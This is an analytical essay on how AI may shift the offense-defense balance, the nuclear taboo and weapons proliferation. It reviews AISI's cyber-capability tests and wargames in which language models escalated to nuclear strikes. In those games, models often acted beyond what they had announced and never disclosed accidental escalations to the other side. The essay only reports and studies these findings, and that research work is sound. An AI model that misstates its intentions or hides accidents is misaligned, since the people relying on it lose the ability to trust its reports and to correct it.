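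A larger advantage for attack may not always be worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. In the worst case, they must arm heavily to keep the peace, and their wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive. This is little comfort to nuclear powers, since a quick conventional defeat might lead them to use nuclear weapons.

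### What happens when both sides have more

Jervis compared the costs of attack and defence, and many later writers treated the balance between them as a fixed feature of an era's technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked instead how the balance changes as both sides invest more. They think this matters for AI because much of AI's effect is to give armed forces more of what they already have. Copying a program costs very little, and automation may make drones cheap enough to build in huge numbers.

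In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several places along a border. The defender does not know which, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses its own at a few. Only so many troops can usefully fight in one place, and the attacker needs a local advantage to break through.

In a simple example, an attacker can cross a border at ten places, each with room for one division, and loses two divisions for every one it overcomes. If each side has two divisions and the defender spreads its force evenly, it has a fifth of a division at each place. The attacker sends a full division to two of them, loses two-fifths of each, and gets 1.2 divisions across the border.

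| Divisions on each side | Divisions that break through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row, but the attacker does better at first and then fails completely. With five divisions, the defender can keep half a division everywhere, which is enough to stop a full one. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost was one reason the French did not extend the Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border.

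The pattern appears when the defender has the advantage wherever both sides commit fully, and when the defender can eventually cover every place. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship faces ten missiles and fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success. About two missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, about 20 get through, and the ship is worse off. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever put enough interceptors in the sky to block every path, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

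Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing drone swarms to help attackers first. They think it plausible, but far from certain, that a large enough swarm could later close every gap in a target's defences, because defending drones can hover nearby, coordinate closely and attack several enemies in turn.

### A toy model of software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to "zero days", software flaws that an attacker can exploit because the software's makers and users do not yet know about them. A toy model shows how this works. A system has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any one of them with chance x, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds at once. The chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw the defender missed is then:

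P = 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10

When both sides search badly, they seldom find the same flaws, so better tools mostly give the attacker more to use, but once both search very well, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds. The last column of the table differs only in assuming that a fifth of the flaws the defender found are still unrepaired at the time of the attack.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker holds a usable flaw, if repairs are instant | Attacker holds a usable flaw, if a fifth of repairs are late |
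|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 95% | 39% | 92% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

Slow patching removes almost all of the defender's eventual advantage. This matters because AI most directly speeds up finding flaws, while a hospital or power company may still have to test a repair and shut down equipment to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag in cyber defence, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that defenders eventually gain the advantage assumes companies invest in defence.

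The number of flaws matters too. If a system had 1,000 flaws and each side found 99 per cent of them, the attacker would know of about ten that the defender had missed. Both sides would have to find 9,999 in every 10,000 to bring the chance of any usable flaw back down to about 9 per cent. New software also brings new flaws, so the defender would have to keep finding them faster than programmers created them.

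The toy model understates the defender's chances because it leaves some things out. Other barriers in a network may stop an attacker who has found a flaw. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They think defence would clearly gain in the long run if its tools could find the great majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

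### How well AI models can hack

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, uses tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on each task or asked them how long it would take, then estimated the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

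In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or increasing slightly less than threefold each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold each year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the test had become too easy to measure the newest models well.

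AISI also lets models attack imitation company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete it. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent, so the test does not establish which model is better.

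These results are strong evidence that models can plan and carry out a long attack, but much weaker evidence about the balance between attack and defence, because nobody was defending the networks and the models started with access to them. AISI says the results do not show how the models would perform against real, defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under the company's own safety rules. This judgement supports AISI's finding that attack skills are advancing quickly, but it does not measure how much the same model would help a defender.

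More capable models could also change what cyberattacks are used for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, written for RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) notes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly had tactical uses and fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks that the main limit has been a shortage of experts and that AI will ease it. A state that could attack many power grids, ports and military networks at once would have a weapon closer in effect to bombing, and its victim would have more reason to consider a military response.

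### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same skills. AISI says they have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on how to do this. But attackers can use these tools too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may therefore also speed up attacks. It cites a study arguing that attackers already have the advantage in biology.

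The order in which the two sides get the tools may matter more than the tools. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that whoever moves first has a large but perishable advantage. In the toy model, if the defender finds 95 per cent of the flaws and the attacker finds half, the attacker has about a 22 per cent chance of holding one that works. If those shares are reversed, the attacker's chance is 99.8 per cent. A company that gave defenders its newest model a few months early could therefore do a lot of good, if they used the time to install repairs.

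First access could also make a crisis worse. Danzig points out that a state with a lead could plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's software to deter it. If the opponent discovered them in military networks, it would have to work out whether they were meant for spying or for preparing a first strike.

CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence in cyberspace. AI makes computer networks larger and more complex, but may reduce the number of connections that defenders must watch. It can replace people who make predictable mistakes, though AI components are often vulnerable themselves.

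### RAND's four competitions

In a broader study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette, Edward Geist and five other RAND researchers looked separately at quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

They expect AI to favour larger numbers of weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how they used the Lanchester square law, an old model of combat in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. In 1945 Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 propeller fighter, but three times as many P-51s would have cancelled out that advantage. By the same law, 950 simple drones would defeat 300 jets that were each nine times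 as lethal, with about 300 drones left over.

The study estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the American XQ-58 Valkyrie, so the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the 300 jets. However, the square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy. If the jets could fight the drones one at a time, for instance by using longer-range missiles, strength would grow only in proportion to numbers, and the jets would win easily, with a strength of 2,700 against 950.

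Large numbers of cheap drones do not clearly favour the attacker, because a defender can buy them too. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, also from RAND, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think such drones could allow the United States to deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces. If that power were the invader, the drones would strengthen conventional deterrence by denial.

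Burdette and colleagues agree with Geist's earlier book that deception can offset better sensors if armed forces invest in it. They add that AI could time troop movements to avoid passing satellites. Better hiding and deception could favour either attack or defence. The Allies' false clues before the Normandy landings in 1944 forced Germany to spread its troops out, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, so better deception might help an invader more than the country it invades.

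Burdette and colleagues expect AI to change command less. They think "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them, will still work better than either one brilliant central planner or swarms that decide for themselves, because headquarters and front-line units will still know different things. An army that already trusts its junior officers may gain more from AI than one that does not, whichever of them is attacking.

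They are most optimistic about defence in cyber war. At present a defender has to protect millions of lines of code, and an attacker needs only one flaw in them. AI could help programmers write software with far fewer flaws, which would avoid some of the delay in patching. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the study, this could make military networks more resilient in the long term, but attackers will always be able to get into some of them. An AI program that guards a whole network would also be a valuable target, because whoever took control of it could reach everything it protected.

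### What drones have done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap drones, though most of them use little AI. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Some long-range models can fly about 1,000 kilometres without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. Both features make jamming, which has been one of the cheapest defences, less effective. If jamming stopped eight drones in ten and self-steering reduced that to two, four times as many would reach their targets.

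On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian bomber bases with small drones that its agents had brought into Russia in trucks. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, so Ukraine had damaged part of Russia's nuclear forces without having nuclear weapons itself.

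The raid shows how vulnerable expensive aircraft are when parked in the open. It is weaker evidence about AI, because its success depended mainly on about 18 months of secret preparation by people. Russia could reduce the danger by sheltering, guarding and dispersing its aircraft. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and its missiles and submarines could still retaliate. A similar raid by the United States would be far more dangerous, because Russian leaders might take it for the start of a disarming strike.

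At the front, drones have often helped the defender, because an attacker has to gather vehicles and move them across open ground, where drones can find and hit them. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that a transparent battlefield favours defence but raises the risk of pre-emption. Forces that cannot hide have a reason to fire before the enemy destroys them.

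The political scientist Stephen Biddle doubted in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that new weapons had transformed the war in Ukraine. Attackers broke through where defences were shallow and thinly held, as near Kharkiv in 2022, and struggled where they were deep and well prepared. Drones have become far more numerous since he wrote, so his comparison with earlier wars may no longer fully hold. But attackers have since advanced slowly and with heavy losses, which does not suggest that drones have made it easy to take ground.

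### Can anyone measure the balance?

Biddle's explanation raises a problem for the idea that technology favours attack or defence. If results depend on how well armies prepare and fight, it is hard to tell how much of a victory to credit to technology. For example, if an attack fails although the attacker spent four times as much as the defender, defence may have had a great advantage, or the attacker's officers may have wasted most of the money.

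Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered critics who said the balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. They defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. An analyst can try to remove differences in skill by assuming that both sides use their weapons as well as possible. That gives a clearer answer about the technology, but a government deciding whether to attack has to consider how skilled the actual armies are. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still treats it as an open question whether technology, geography and human factors together form a balance that affects the likelihood of war.

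SCSP thinks the side that learns and adapts fastest will win, and Burdette and colleagues say using AI is as much an organisational challenge as a technical one. If they are right, the same drones and software could favour attack in one war and defence in the next.

The cyber balance is also hard to judge because people use the term to mean different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings, including the temptation to attack, the damage done, the power to coerce and the effort required. These can change in different directions. For example, AI could make intrusions easier while better backups reduced the damage. The paper suggests that deciding which side AI favours is probably not very useful, since governments should try to strengthen defence either way.

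Garfinkel and Dafoe define the balance between attack and defence only for a particular aim, kind of conflict and set of opponents. In a war over Taiwan, for example, cheap drones might make it harder for China to land an army and easier for either side to destroy aircraft on the ground. China would then have less reason to invade, but once a war seemed likely, both sides would have more reason to strike first.

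## Does AI weaken the nuclear taboo?

A government that is losing a conventional war, or thinks it could disarm its rival, may still refrain from using nuclear weapons because its leaders regard their use as illegitimate. AI can weaken that restraint only where people already feel it, and political scientists disagree about how strongly they do.

### How the taboo grew

Tannenwald reports that about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the Second World War approved of the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. Many officials expected it to become an ordinary weapon. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the highest-ranking American officer, predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as other countries had them.

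After the Second World War, people could see the atomic bomb as just a bigger explosive, like the bombs dropped on cities, or as a weapon to be set apart, like poison gas, which armies had used successfully in the First World War and then left unused in the Second. American officials played down reports of radiation sickness from Japan, apparently because they feared the comparison with gas.

Tannenwald describes four ways in which nuclear weapons came to seem more like gas:

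- Protest movements put pressure on governments. In 1950 a communist-led peace council began a petition to ban the bomb, and 500 million people signed it.
- Rival governments used morality against each other. The Soviet Union kept proposing a ban while building its own weapons, and the United States felt obliged to join disarmament talks.
- Individual leaders held back. President Harry Truman halted further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, once he had received reports and photographs of the effects. He later kept the weapons in civilian custody.
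- Each year without nuclear use strengthened the expectation that nobody would use the weapons.

In 1948 the United Nations put nuclear, chemical and biological weapons into a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", which set them apart from ordinary arms. Tannenwald thinks the taboo took firm hold only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. As it grew stronger, people came to take it for granted instead of weighing the case for nuclear use each time.

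### What people say they would do

Surveys suggest the public is less committed to the taboo than this history implies. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda. About one in five preferred nuclear weapons when a conventional strike was equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave participants a much stronger moral reason to reject a nuclear strike. Participants read about a war in which the United States could either invade Iran, losing about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Some read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill two million. Even among those who read that two million would die, close to 60 per cent said they would approve of the strike.

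*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Later surveys found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel, although support fell as the expected number of civilian deaths rose. But when Carpenter and Montgomery reran the Iran survey with changes, including questions about international law, they found that norms against attacking civilians did restrain people. Smetana and Onderco found that Russians opposed even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, which suggests that some people object to the weapon itself.

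Survey participants, unlike leaders, also have no advisers, no allies to consult and no responsibility for the outcome. Reid Pauly studied American wargames from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who played them worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. This is better evidence about leaders, but the players' decisions were also hypothetical. The few real crises all ended without nuclear use, so they cannot show how much pressure the taboo would withstand.

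### Weapons that look humane

Goddard and Larkin think most of this research is too simple because it treats the taboo as a barrier that either holds or fails. In their view, people hold several norms at once and argue about which applies. The objection to any nuclear weapon and the objection to killing civilians have usually led to the same conclusion, because nuclear weapons kill civilians in enormous numbers. The two objections could lead to different conclusions about smaller, more accurate weapons.

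An American Minuteman III warhead has a yield of 300 kilotons and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb has yield settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons and may land within five metres. In 2009 Lieber and Press estimated that an attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. They assumed the weapons would explode in the air, which produces less fallout. China has since built many more silos. Goddard and Larkin themselves stress that no nuclear weapon is precise in a city, and that fire and radiation are hard to predict anywhere.

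They show that the likely effect of such weapons depends on what has restrained leaders until now.

| What restrains leaders | Likely effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|
| Fear of the damage retaliation would do | Use becomes more likely, because a small strike might bring only a small reply |
| Belief that the opponent would really fire | Use becomes less likely, because a threat to use a small weapon is easier to believe |
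| Belief that any nuclear use is wrong | Little changes |
| Belief that killing civilians is wrong | Use becomes more likely |
| Continuing argument between these norms | Uncertain, because it depends on who persuades whom |

The last row is Larkin and Goddard's own argument. Campaigners who call nuclear weapons uniquely indiscriminate may help their opponents, who can reply that the new weapons are different and that a humane person should prefer them. Governments similarly found assassination easier to justify as "targeted killing" once they had drones and precise missiles. In a 2025 interview, *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, Larkin and Goddard said nobody knows how the argument over nuclear weapons will end. They describe how the taboo could change, but have not shown that it is changing.

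### Where AI comes in

An AI adviser could list nuclear use as one option among others, with the gains and losses of each. If the taboo is strongest when nobody weighs the case for nuclear use, the list alone weakens it a little. Human planners have written such lists since the 1940s, but AI could produce them faster and earlier in a crisis, and leaders prone to automation bias might give them too much weight.

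AI could also distance leaders from the act of using nuclear weapons. Truman's change of heart followed photographs of what the bomb had done. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggests that the taboo may rest partly on such horror, and on the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962. Payne doubts that a language model feels either, though it can write about both. A president who read only a model's summary might feel less of them too. This is plausible but hard to test, and such distance isn't new, since missile crews have been far from their targets for decades.

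Finally, AI could make nuclear use look clean. Goddard and Larkin's argument is about guidance and explosive yield, not AI, but it would also apply to a program that located an isolated command bunker and predicted very few civilian deaths. A leader might find the prediction reassuring and have no quick way to check it.

Most of the evidence concerns AI as an adviser and comes from games and questionnaires in which language models choose what a state should do.

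### Payne's 21 crises

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine had only a 40-turn limit.

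Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted their opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. A nuclear-level choice had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps, and the opponent did not learn that it was an accident.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave them descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

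| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, a test explosion, and threats against the enemy's forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one on a military target to several |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
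| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The three models behaved very differently.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1,000 | never | twice, by accident | once, by choice |
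| Action matched announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. Once it moved to nuclear levels, most of its actions went further than it had announced. It often threatened to destroy cities but never chose to. Gemini was the least predictable and the only model to choose an all-out nuclear attack, on the fourth turn of one game.

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. Without one, in a typical game it went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached 450 or higher in all eight of its games. Even then, it described striking only military targets in its written reasons, and both of its all-out attacks were lesser actions that the accident rule escalated. Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training gave the model a high threshold for nuclear use instead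 of an absolute prohibition.

If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins coming in games with deadlines. But the deadlines came with stories about a feared first strike or the overthrow of the government, which may explain part of the change. Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

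No model chose any of the eight concessions. None told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although the instructions prompted them to consider doing so. In a real crisis, failing to disclose an accident could allow a technical failure to start a war.

### Did the models use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games?

Press reports said that the AI models used nuclear weapons in the simulated crises. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has a milder headline but quotes Payne as saying that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use.

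In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's paper, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In all but one game, at least one side reached a score of 450 or higher, which Payne labels tactical use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

However, the label is too broad because it includes scores of 850 and 950, which stand for threats. Payne mentions three occasions on which a state threatened an all-out attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games and nobody fired later, nuclear weapons were used in 17 games, or 81 per cent. The press reports were therefore roughly right about nuclear use, but most of the attacks were limited strikes, not attacks on cities.

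Counting games rather than choices also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. With two players choosing each turn, the 329 turns produced about 658 choices. Payne counted 28 choices at 450 or higher, less than 5 per cent of the total, but left out the final turn of each game. The true share is somewhat higher, because some of the most extreme choices came on final turns. If each choice had a 5 per cent chance of being nuclear, a game with 30 choices would have a 79 per cent chance of including at least one nuclear choice.

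### How often threats worked

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals or threats. The models also issued 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that", of which 27 per cent led to de-escalation.

For choices at 450 or higher, the main text of the paper gives 18 per cent, while an appendix gives 14 per cent, or four cases out of 28. The difference could be a single case. The sample is so small that four cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4 and 33 per cent.

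De-escalation is also a demanding test of deterrence. If one state warns another not to go further and the other stays where it is, the warning has worked, but Payne's measure counts it as a failure. His figures show that threats seldom made an opponent back down, but not how often they stopped an opponent from doing something worse.

### What the game rewarded

The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' scores, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the game ended in mutual destruction only if both chose an all-out attack on the same turn. A state could therefore destroy its rival's cities and win. The models were not given the formula, but after each turn they received both actions and the change in territory, so they had the information to learn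 that restraint lost territory. This makes the absence of concessions less surprising than Payne suggests.

Some of the scenarios also came close to recommending nuclear use. The text of the scenario about a feared first strike said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and Gemini chose its all-out attack there. The text of another said that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that all options must be considered when the nation faced destruction.

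Payne answers that all the models received the same instructions and still behaved differently. In one game with the first-strike scenario, for example, Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions. This is a good reason to trust the differences between the models, but a weaker reason to trust the overall rate of nuclear use, which might have been much lower if the rules had made nuclear war a disaster for both sides.

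### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method on a much larger scale. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises that might escalate. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model had to recommend one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

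Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with a taboo on use, but worry that tools which suggest threats so readily could make them seem normal. A threat does not break the taboo as Tannenwald defines it, but frequent threats might still weaken it, since each one presents nuclear use as something a government might reasonably do.

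Payne's results are closer to the benchmark's than they first appear, because his figure of 95 per cent counts whole games, while the benchmark counts single answers. Measured by choices, nuclear use made up somewhat more than 5 per cent of cases in Payne's study and less than 2 per cent in the benchmark, and threats were far more common than use in both. The remaining gap could easily come from Payne's rules, his deadlines or the different models, since only GPT-5.2 was tested in both.

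The benchmark's most worrying finding may be that the models often answered the same question differently. All five attempts agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some attempts and something milder in others. DeepSeek's model did so for 42 per cent of the questions. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore often get it by asking again.

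The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be accurate, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Three of the eight models chose a nuclear option significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a large nuclear strike.

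A list of five options leaves out most of diplomacy. When the researchers repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. They mostly proposed combinations of the listed options, such as talks backed by pressure. Across all the subjects in the sample, the models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element.

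### Are the models less restrained than people?

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same tasks to human players, so their studies cannot show how the models compare with people. Two earlier studies are often cited in the same debate. In one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had several models run invented countries in a simulated conflict. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

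Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and language models the same war game about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models also reacted strongly to changes in the scenario but hardly distinguished between different kinds of human player. However, the game offered no nuclear options, so its results are not direct evidence about the nuclear taboo.

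Payne compares his models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. But the leaders knew that millions might die, while the models were playing a game with fictional states. It would be fairer to compare the models with people playing the same game, who might also take risks they would avoid in office. The surveys on Iran suggest that many Americans would approve of using nuclear weapons in an imaginary war. The models may therefore be about as restrained as the public and less restrained than presidents.

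The results may not apply to other models or even to differently worded prompts. One study that Jensen and colleagues cite found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Developers have replaced several of the models since the tests, and an armed force would probably add its own instructions, documents and software. Payne's warning that a model can look cautious in one test and aggressive in the next will probably still apply to newer models.

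No government is known to have given a language model the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will keep that decision. The games would be more directly relevant if officials used similar models as advisers. But nobody in either study received advice from the models, so neither study shows whether it would have changed a person's mind.

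### How officials might come to think about nuclear war

Leo Keay's central argument in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, is that AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation. He thinks Payne's abstract games reveal little about real crises, and runs his own simulations, which include an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030. He supplies an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, and repeats each scenario hundreds of times to see which paths lead to nuclear use.

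In Keay's simulations, states tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a regional war, not when their own survival is at stake. The strikes usually remain limited and seldom bring a clear victory. Most wars end in stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage. Keay reports that exercises with human players also suggested that nuclear use is most likely when a state faces defeat in a regional war. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because his model had already received material from wargames.

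Keay hopes such simulations will make leaders more careful by showing them where a crisis could get out of control and which of their assumptions are weak. He wants people to keep making the decisions. Nuclear strategists have only a few historical crises to learn from, so a tool that exposes a bad assumption before a war could be very useful.

The same tool could also weaken the taboo. Keay concludes that limited nuclear war is dangerous and morally sobering, but "not purely suicidal". An official who had seen hundreds of simulated nuclear wars end in a stalemate might see a small strike as a manageable risk. But no two nuclear powers have ever fought a limited nuclear war, and the simulations rest on text written by people without that experience. Goddard and Larkin similarly worry that just asking about nuclear use in surveys may lead participants to find it more acceptable.

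Researchers could test this directly by giving officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and comparing how many consider or choose nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues call for such studies, and for expert answers to their own scenarios.

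## Does AI speed the making and spread of weapons of mass destruction?

Nuclear deterrence works between governments that can identify each other and have cities to lose. It might not stop a small group from secretly releasing a disease, because the group might be impossible to identify and have little to lose. One of the five problems Mitre described to the Senate was that AI could help more people or governments make weapons of mass destruction. If it did, threats of retaliation would protect against less of the danger.

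### Whom retaliation can deter

Suppose an attack would be worth V to the attacker if it worked, and has a chance s of working. Preparing it costs C. The victim has a chance a of identifying and punishing the attacker, who would then lose D. The attack pays when:

sV > C + aD

Suppose a successful attack is worth 50 units to the attacker, takes 5 units to mount and has a one-in-two chance of success. A government that would lose 1,000 units in retaliation should hold back once it sees more than a 2 per cent chance of punishment. A group with no territory, whose members expect to die anyway, may have almost nothing to lose in retaliation. Better ways of tracing attacks would not deter such a group, but defences that cut the attack's chance of success below 10 per cent would.

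The 2 per cent figure overstates how easy it is to deter governments, because a victim may not act on weak evidence. If investigators were 60 per cent sure which government was responsible, retaliation would have a 40 per cent chance of hitting the wrong country. An attacker that expected its victim to hesitate could judge its own risk of retaliation to be near zero.

Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is especially hard with disease. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants widely expected attackers to use biological weapons covertly, and the first sign might be an unexplained cluster of illness. Governments with such weapons also almost never admit having them, so rivals may not know whom to warn.

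Biological weapons also affect nuclear doctrine. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept their non-proliferation commitments, but reserved the right to change this promise if the biological threat grew. By adding to that threat, AI could give governments a reason to widen their nuclear threats, while also making it harder to know whom to threaten.

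### Why materials still limit nuclear and chemical weapons

Anyone trying to make a weapon of mass destruction needs knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and equipment. AI models mainly supply knowledge, so they help most when the maker lacks knowledge.

| Weapon | Main limits | What AI eases most | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material and the plants that produce it | Calculation and engineering | Getting the material without detection |
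| Chemical | Controlled ingredients, safe production, delivery | Technical knowledge | Making and delivering a large enough quantity |
| Biological | Hands-on skill across many steps | Planning and troubleshooting | Laboratory work, storage, delivery |

Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent more than 80 per cent of its money on the plants that made this material and only about 4 per cent on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the weapons. If an AI had done all of Los Alamos's work for free, the project would have cost about 4 per cent less.

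The plants are also hard to hide, and international inspectors can count the material that passes through them. Buchanan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where the relevant materials, skills and tools are spread across ordinary research and commerce.

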